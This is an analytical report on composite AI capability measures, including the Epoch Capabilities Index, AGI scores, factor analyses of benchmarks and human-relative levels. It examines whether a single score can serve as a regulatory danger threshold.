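Suppose Test A and Test B both have a slope of 0.1. Alder, the hypothetical system from the earlier examples, scores 73% on Test A and 50% on Test B. By the formula, Alder's capability is 10 points above Test A's difficulty and equal to Test B's difficulty, so Test B is 10 points harder.

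Two more hypothetical systems, Birch and Cedar, have each taken only one test. Birch scored 73% on Test A, and Cedar scored 50% on Test B. Their capabilities are equal, even though they have no test in common. With real data, the slopes are also unknown and many models link the tests, so the program has to solve for all the unknowns at once.

Two tests can also be linked when no model has taken both. If some models took Tests A and B, and others took Tests B and C, Test B connects A to C, though the errors in the two links add up. Old benchmarks are useful for this even when they are trivial for current models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* names several that Epoch AI kept, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

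If nothing connects two groups of tests, the program could move one whole group up or down the scale without changing any prediction. Any distance it reported between them would come from its starting assumptions. This is a practical problem for developers who build their own version of the index. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The adapted index's values are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the notes, because the internal and external data overlap so little.

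### What a point means

The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so predictions stay the same if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by hand. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. A value of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values or through the scores it predicts on particular benchmarks.

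Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the choice of curve, because stretching the top of the scale and bending the curves to match would leave the predictions unchanged. The scores are therefore better evidence of the models' order than of the distances between them.

The distances can be checked against a separate measure. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The median $R^2$ for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

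A common scale also allows comparisons that no single test could support. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the model tested and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a test date and had a model with an ECI value, so the larger figure may partly reflect how the researchers estimated missing dates.

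In early September 2026 Epoch AI published these values, among many others:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
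| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 later that month. OpenAI has since released more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

The intervals of the last four models in the table overlap almost completely, so the index cannot rank them with any confidence. All four estimates are above 160, but all four intervals extend below it, so a rule with a cut-off of 160 would have to specify whether the estimate or one end of the interval counts. The choice matters because an interval of about six points covers roughly five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

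Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even when its own scores have not changed. A model could therefore move above or below a fixed cut-off because of other models' results.

Revising the list of tests can have a much larger effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a different composite, the Intelligence Index, which it changed repeatedly in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports the same two models' scores under three versions of the index.

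| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

With a cut-off of 60, both models would have crossed the threshold under version 4.1.1, but neither would have under version 4.2, which came out days later. The company had sensibly removed a saturated science test and added harder material, but anyone who uses such an index in a rule has to fix the version or recalculate the cut-off after every change. The tie at 53 also hides differences between the models. Fable 5.1 did better on knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra did better on software tasks and office automation.

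### Typical results or best results

A composite score can measure upper-bound performance only if evaluators put best results into it. Epoch AI tests most models several times on the benchmarks it runs itself. It reported a mean of 55% over 16 runs for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings but could not identify which ones, because test administrators often do not publish them.

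Other scores come from leaderboards or from developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and says Epoch AI uses its own runs and independent leaderboards to limit this bias. Ho and colleagues note that scores from outside sources are generally not produced with the same harness for every model. They list some reasoning settings as part of the model's name, as in "o3-high".

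The index therefore mixes averages over repeated runs with figures that developers may have selected. That makes it a reasonable summary of how models perform in ordinary tests, but not an estimate of the most a determined user could get out of them. A regulator who wanted that estimate would have to collect the best result on each benchmark for every model used to fit the index, because the difficulty estimates depend on all the models.

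### Saturated and faulty tests

A benchmark provides little information about models that score close to 0% or 100% on it. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a score of 99% corresponds to a capability 11 points lower than a score of 99.9%. On a test of 1,000 questions, nine answers would account for that difference. The Bayesian fit gives such scores little influence, so a saturated test adds little error to the combined score but also almost no information.

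Because a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, one that scored above 90% on all but three of the benchmarks would get no value to compare with a threshold, however capable it was. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but in practice it extends only as far as the hardest tests with usable results. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models had done well on them.

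Faulty questions are harder to deal with. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues used, gives a model 500 real software problems and runs automatic checks on its solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had checks that reject correct solutions.

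A programmer who solved every problem correctly might then score only 84%. The formula doesn't account for this, because its curve always rises to 100%. If a model solved 95% of the problems correctly, and the faulty checks rejected its correct answers in proportion, it would score about 80%. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the formula would estimate its capability about 16 points too low. Only part of this error would reach the model's index value, because other benchmarks count too. The faulty checks also affect every model, so the program would account for some of the lowering by rating the benchmark as harder than it is. But strong models would bunch together just below 84%, and small differences between their scores would be weak evidence of differences in ability.

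The same audit found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. A model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass a check that rejects other correct solutions, so the two faults together can rank it above a model that is better at programming.

Because models link the tests, leaked answers can also distort the ranking of models that never saw them. Suppose Alder had memorised answers to Test A and would otherwise have scored 50% on it, the same as on Test B. The two tests would then be equally difficult, and Birch, with 73% on Test A, would really be 10 points more capable than Cedar, but the program would rate them as equal because Alder's score was inflated. One bad score has far less influence when the fit includes hundreds of models, but the problem remains if many of them trained on the same leaked answers.

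More benchmarks help only if they add new information. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count double. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks has much the same effect. The researchers think their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They suggest choosing benchmarks more carefully or giving the reliable ones more weight, which would bring back some of the judgement that the statistics seemed to remove.

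### Why a specialist scores low

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This can happen because a single capability value has to account for all of the model's scores. Suppose ten benchmarks each have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 95% on one of them and 27% on each of the others. Ignoring the small penalty, the best-fitting capability predicts the model's average score, 34%, on all ten benchmarks, which corresponds to an ECI of about 143. The model would have an ECI of 179 based on its best benchmark alone.

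Real differences are usually smaller. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, which Epoch AI gives as its reason for using one number. Whether such correlations reflect a single underlying ability is still disputed. However, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern.

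To show such strengths, Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulty and slope estimates from the general index and recalculates each model's capability using only the relevant benchmarks. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. The domain scores cannot show which field is advancing faster, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

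Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so the cyber version needed 34 additional benchmarks. A model that gained a new hacking ability would therefore cross a threshold on the general index only if it also improved at something else.

### Averages, maxima and the AGI score

A composite score can also start from a list of abilities that a general intelligence should have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential model of human cognitive abilities, and adapts human psychological tests for AI systems.

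The ten domains are mathematics, general knowledge, literacy, reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing, speed, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. Each counts for 10% of the AGI score, so the score is the average of the ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

An average allows strength in one domain to make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and the most that this could cost it was ten percentage points. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no such memory should not be called general at all, because weak memory also limits reasoning and learning. He replaces the average with a family of means, in which an exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. For domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the mean is

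$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the scores). Lower values of $p$ give more influence to the weakest domain, and higher values give more to the strongest.

Consider two systems tested in two domains, one scoring 0.6 in both and the other 1.0 and 0.2.

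| Way of combining | (0.6, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ($p \to -\infty$) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean ($p=0$) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary average ($p=1$) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Maximum ($p \to \infty$) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The two systems have the same average, but the balanced one has the higher geometric mean and the specialist has the higher maximum. Every row uses the same scores, so the ranking depends entirely on the method of combining them.

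Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single exponent. He calls the result an area-under-the-curve score and applies it to the domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. He gives the average of those domain scores for GPT-5 as 58%.

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area-under-the-curve score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
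| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The 16% for GPT-5 depends largely on how the calculation handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero whenever one score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a constant, one millionth. With ten domains, a constant a thousand times smaller would halve the result to about 8%, and one a thousand times larger would double it. The 24% also depends partly on the constant. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but more than triple the geometric mean.

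Fourati supports GPT-5's 24% score by comparing it with the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on that test, which Fourati notes is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because designers choose how hard a benchmark is, so one could find others on which GPT-5 scores near 58%. Similar percentages also don't show that two tests measure the same thing.

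Fourati's more basic argument, that an average can hide a crippling weakness, is sound for judging whether a system is general, but it matters much less for a danger threshold. If the specialist scored 1.0 in cyber-attack, its 0.2 in the other domain might not hinder an attacker at all. Adding a third domain in which it scored zero would lower its ordinary average from 0.60 to 0.40 and its geometric mean from 0.45 to zero, but would not change its maximum score or its ability to attack.

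## Whether one score can rank different kinds of systems

An irrelevant test can lower a specialized system's average score because an average treats every ability as an amount of the same thing. Some critics of general scores reject that treatment, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that for many pairs of systems there is therefore no fact about which is more capable.

### Total and partial orders

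A total order ranks every pair of items, as height does for people, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, Test 2 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| C | 45 | 35 | 40.0 | 38.3 |

System A leads at equal weights, but System B leads once Test 1's share of the weight falls below 40%, as it does when Test 2 counts double. If the threshold is 56, only A exceeds it at equal weights, and only B exceeds it when Test 2 counts double.

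System C trails both of the others on both tests, so it comes last whatever the weights. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The dominant system ranks higher under any positive weights. If neither system dominates the other and their scores differ, which one ranks higher depends on the weights.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a strong version of the objection in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures of animal cognition and no common one. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could come close to doing. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything,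 so a general-purpose mind will always be worse than specialised ones at their own jobs.

The philosopher Vincent Müller wrote in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, who both write about machine superintelligence, seem to assume that intelligent agents are "totally-ordered in the mathematical sense". This would mean that any two agents can be ranked against each other. Some of Bostrom's readers reply that his argument does not need a one-dimensional scale.

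*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, raises doubts about the distances on a scale. Kelly and Müller's objection goes further because they question the order of the systems, which is all a threshold needs.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, answers Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He argues that "better" has a clear meaning even when ability has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. Felten expects that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, one dimension at a time. His argument works best when the gap is large, but a threshold also has to sort systems close to the cut-off, where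 gaps are small and one system is less likely to be better than another on every dimension.

Requiring dominance would be too strict for many purposes. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes that chimpanzees beat adult humans at some mental tasks. Chimpanzees still depend on humans for survival, because humans are much better at reshaping the world. But this argument replaces general intelligence with one particular ability, and a regulator could set a cut-off on that ability directly.

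### Correlated abilities

One number may hold most of the information in AI systems' scores if their abilities are correlated, as physical abilities are. Good sprinters tend to be good jumpers, so it is useful to call someone fit, even though the faster of two people doesn't always jump higher.

Models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 rank a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders about 20% of the time, rising to about 25% at a correlation of 0.68.

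With twelve unrelated tests, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on every test in only 0.05% of cases. If every pair of tests instead had a correlation of 0.79, the figure would rise to about 40%. Correlations this high would therefore allow many more pairs of models to be ranked without choosing weights for the tests, but more than half would still be unranked.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

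### What the factor analyses found

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden variables that could explain the correlations between many tests. Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904, after finding that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He called the shared variable general intelligence. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

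Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both methods to a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations, from 89 different models, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. In the principal component analysis, one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. To decide how many factors were real, Zhu compared the data with random numbers in a table of the same size. One factor was far stronger than chance would produce, and no other factor passed the test.

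Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with numerical criteria, before the analysis. One predicted a dominant general factor, which had to account for over 50% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The factor accounted for 74.5%.

Zhu also predicted that much of this factor reflects progress over time. The factor followed release date fairly closely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Zhu then removed the effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, expecting the factor's share to fall by at least 15 points. It fell by 14.9, so Zhu reported that part of the hypothesis as failed. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the near miss is uninformative. When the analysis used one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

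Zhu's other failed prediction was that four "economic" benchmarks would form their own factor once the effect of release date was removed. These benchmarks imitate paid professional work and tasks that require many steps with tools.

However, a single number still lost some information. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors 81%. The gain was about as large for the eight other benchmarks, so it was not specific to the economic ones. The three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

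Zhu concludes that a leaderboard of models released months apart largely ranks them along an axis that tracks release date. A regulator's cut-off on a general score may therefore work much like a cut-off on release date. It would be good at separating this year's leading models from those of two years ago, but worse at separating two models released in the same month.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and different kind of sample, more than 4,000 open models from Hugging Face's public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. It analyzed the models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The study specified six rival structures and tested how well each explained the answers, rather than deriving one from the data.

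They preferred a structure with a general factor plus an independent factor for each benchmark. A general factor alone predicted unseen answers less accurately. Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, predicted the answers about as well as the preferred structure but explained the correlations between benchmarks less well. The general factor also increased reliably with model size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly depended on size.

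Hardy and colleagues also found some support for Kelly's claim about trade-offs. Models with a chat template or instruction training did much better on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a reasoning test. They suggest that training for obedience may slightly damage flexible reasoning. These are correlations among models that other people had trained, so another difference between the models could be responsible.

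The effect on rankings is more worrying for thresholds. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, correcting for noise and for who had submitted each model, the new ranking disagreed with the leaderboard on about 17% of pairs. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one kept its place. A threshold for exceptional ability has to identify exactly those models. However, many of the entries were modified copies of a few base models, so rankings of leading companies' models may be steadier.

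Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, analyzes the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it estimates missing scores from similar models. One component, with positive weights on all the benchmarks that mattered most to it, accounted for about half the variation in scores. That is much less than Zhu's 79.4%, probably in part because Epoch's tests were more varied and included video and computer use.

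Another component was only borderline significant, but it had a clear pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and low if they were good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, which explains the title.

### Why the general factor exists

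Such a strong general factor could arise in at least two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers with large budgets improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

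The difference matters for a threshold on general ability. If the deep explanation is right, a high general score is evidence that a system may have dangerous skills nobody has tested, whereas under the contingent explanation it is little guide to any skill that developers have not worked on. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and Claude did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. A better test would be to see whether the general factor predicts results on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but this is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

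A commentary on Kelly's essay in The New Atlantis warns against "false reification", the mistake of treating intelligence as a single bounded thing because there is a word for it. Under the contingent explanation, people could make that mistake with AI, because the factor would be a real pattern in the scores but would be caused by the market, not the models.

### Adding a different kind of system

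All three studies covered only language models, which have similar designs, train on similar data and compete for the same customers. A general factor describes only the systems whose scores were used to calculate it. In the following invented example, five language models and a chess engine take a writing test and a chess test.

| System | Writing | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Language model 1 | 20 | 10 |
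| Language model 2 | 35 | 20 |
| Language model 3 | 50 | 25 |
| Language model 4 | 65 | 40 |
| Language model 5 | 80 | 45 |
| Chess engine | 0 | 100 |

Among the language models, writing and chess scores have a correlation of 0.99, so a single number would describe these models almost perfectly. Adding the chess engine changes the correlation to −0.35, and that number no longer describes the whole group.

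Real specialist systems have the same profile. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human player and could do nothing else. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins cannot even take a law exam or a coding test. If an evaluator records those tests as zeros, the model's average will be very low, and if the evaluator leaves them blank, there will be almost no scores to average. The Epoch Capabilities Index requires four usable scores, so it would probably give such a model no value. Yet a protein model might help someone design a toxin more than a chatbot with a far higher general score would.

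The factor analyses therefore give good reasons to rank general-purpose language models by one score, at least roughly, but no reason to apply the same cut-off to specialised biological models or to exempt those models because they fall below it.

### One factor and one dangerous task

Even among language models, a general score leaves room for surprises on any particular task. Suppose that general ability and cyber-attack ability both follow a bell curve across models, and that the correlation between them is $r$. For a model whose general score is $z$ standard deviations above the average, the expected cyber-attack score is $rz$, and individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of

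$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Even at a very high correlation of 0.9, the scatter is still 44% as wide as it would be if the general score were unknown. Suppose danger begins one standard deviation above the average in cyber-attack ability, and a regulator sets the cut-off one standard deviation above the average general score.

| Correlation | Chance that a model of average general ability is dangerous | Chance that a model half a standard deviation below the cut-off is dangerous |
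|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 18% |

With a correlation of 0.7, a regulator who cleared a hundred models of average general ability would clear about eight dangerous ones.

The calculation also makes the general score look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that models differ from the score's predictions only by chance. A developer can train a model specifically for cyber-attack, which raises that ability above the level the general score predicts. People who want a dangerous model have a reason to do this, so the correlation is likely to be weakest for the models that pose the most risk.

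### A universal measure of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to rank every possible system. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, however it works, so a person, a crow, a chess engine and a language model all qualify.

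An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, which are numbers showing how well the agent is doing. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that guess wins only 18% of the time, and guessing two heads wins 81%. An agent that doesn't know which coins it has must notice the bias and adapt.

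Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment in the set $E$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

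The measure gives every agent one number, so any two agents can be ranked. Legg and Hutter answer the objection about weights by replacing human judgement with a rule that gives simpler environments more weight. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats their measure as one of a large family whose weights can be any non-negative numbers. The dispute over System A and System B therefore becomes a dispute over whether simplicity is the right rule.

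Simplicity, measured by the length of a program, depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose agent P earns a reward of 1 in environment X and nothing in environment Y, while agent Q does the reverse.

| | Length of X | Length of Y | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference machine 1 | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.125 | 0.031 |
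| Reference machine 2 | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.031 | 0.125 |

The order of the agents reverses although neither has changed. A program for one machine can run on another through a translator, so the two lengths differ by at most the translator's length. Defenders can cite this limit, but even a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of a million. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the measure is subjective for this reason.

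*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes up Legg and Hutter's suggestion to settle on a very simple reference machine, such as the one with the fewest internal states. That would stop evaluators from choosing a machine that favours their own system. But the choice would still be a convention, and there is no evidence that environments with short descriptions on that machine are the ones people care about.

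The measure is also impossible to calculate, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is impossible to compute too. Researchers can only approximate the measure with a sample of environments, and choosing the sample reintroduces human judgement.

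*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that universal intelligence gives the simplest problems a very high weight. This is a particular problem for a threshold meant to detect danger. A realistic simulation of a biology laboratory would need a very long program. Even if that program were only 100 bits longer than the program for a coin game, the simulation's weight would be about $10^{30}$ times smaller. An agent could therefore become expert at making pathogens with no visible change in its universal intelligence score.

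### Capability and generality as separate quantities

Universal psychometrics is a research programme that tries to test humans, other animals and machines with common methods. José Hernández-Orallo, the computer scientist most associated with it, made the case for it in his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. He and colleagues later proposed measuring capability and generality separately instead of combining them into a single idea of general intelligence. Capability is how much difficulty a system can handle overall, while generality is how evenly it handles different tasks of the same difficulty.

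Suppose there are ten kinds of task, each with versions from difficulty 0 to 10. A generalist solves every kind up to difficulty 5. A specialist solves five of the kinds up to difficulty 10 and cannot do the other five at all. Their limits both average 5, so they have the same capability. Generality is higher when the limits vary less, so the generalist, whose limits are all the same, is more general than the specialist, whose limits have a standard deviation of 5.

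A general factor is a property of a population of systems, so adding a chess engine to the sample can make it disappear. A language model's generality doesn't depend on which other systems are in the sample, because generality is a property of a single system. This is an advantage when the systems are very different.

Measuring capability and generality separately requires a scale of difficulty that applies to every kind of task, and the evaluator must decide which kinds to include. Two numbers also don't give a total order, because a system with higher capability and lower generality has no fixed rank against one with lower capability and higher generality. Capability is still an average, so the specialist would fall below a cut-off of 6.

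### Stating what a score is meant to measure

Much of this disagreement arises because nobody has tied the scores to a clear idea of ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark result is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement, so every evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability. They describe five such theories, all developed for testing people, and don't claim that any is best.

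Most AI evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, in which a score is true ability plus random error and every question counts equally. Item response theory, which the Epoch Capabilities Index adapts, gives more weight to questions that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Two systems with the same score can therefore get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has four equally difficult questions, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5, where a higher slope means that the question separates test-takers more sharply. One system answers only the high-slope questions correctly, and another only the low-slope ones. Both score 50%, so they are equal under classical test theory. Under item response theory, their abilities are about 0.86 and −0.86, on a scale where 0 is the ability that matches the questions' difficulty.

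Jo and Wilson add that all these theories assume errors are random, and that AI systems violate this assumption. A language model's score can shift in a consistent direction when someone rewords the questions or changes the sampling settings. A test that uses a single fixed wording may therefore rank two models in the wrong order, however many questions it contains.

Cognitive diagnostic models, another of the five theories, replace the single scale with a list of skills, each of which a system either has or lacks. They also specify which skills each task needs. Some tasks need every skill on their list, while others need any one of them. Suppose a system can find a weakness in a network but can't avoid detection. It will usually fail at an attack that needs both skills, but if the target has no monitoring, the first skill is enough. The system's score is the same in both cases, so a regulator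 who sees only the score can't tell whether the system is capable of the attack.

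## Measuring AI against human performance

A regulator who learns that a system solved 60% of the tasks on a cyber test still has to work out what the score means outside the test. Human performance is a more familiar measure, so the threshold can be set at the skill of the median professional, or at a task that takes an expert sixteen hours. Regulators who set a threshold this way assume that the tasks that are hard for people are roughly the ones that are hard for machines, and that the evaluator chose the right people for the comparison.

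### Levels relative to human players

The simplest comparison is a contest in a single domain. Computer chess climbed through most of the possible levels in fifty years.

| Level | Meaning | Computer chess |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly below human | The system can do nothing its human opponents can't | 1966, against a master |
| Below human | Weaker overall, with some surprising moves | 1986, against a master |
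| Par-human | Wins some games and loses some | 1991, a home computer against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | About 2016 |

The next two levels are strongly superhuman and optimal. A strongly superhuman system is so far ahead of people that they may not understand how it wins, and an optimal system plays perfectly. Computers reached optimal play in checkers by 2007. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so in that game an optimal system is no better than a practised human.

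A system strictly below human level will not surprise its operators with a tactic, but one at human level may beat them. If a system is efficient, its operators can no longer expect to find a better move that it missed.

These levels depend on the opponent. The home computer of 1991 could match a strong amateur but would have lost to the world champion, so a "par-human" cut-off has to specify which humans. Systems also don't always pass through the levels in order. Go programs that could beat the best professionals lost to intermediate players who had learned one of the programs' weaknesses, so the programs were superhuman in ordinary play but not efficient.

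### Percentiles and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) extended the comparison to general ability. It classifies AI systems on a grid by performance, measured mostly in percentiles of skilled adults, and by generality.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator | Online work done by people |
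| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least 50th percentile | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The general column dates from September 2023. Morris and colleagues call all the placements approximate and say that a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks.

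To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks and "most" means more than half. A system at the 99th percentile on six tasks and the 20th on the other four is Exceptional, while one at the 95th percentile on all ten is only Expert. A system that outdid every biologist at designing pathogens but was no better than an unskilled person at most other tasks would be an Emerging AGI, the second-lowest of the six levels. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mix of levels each model reaches across tasks. They also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter, for example if it masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

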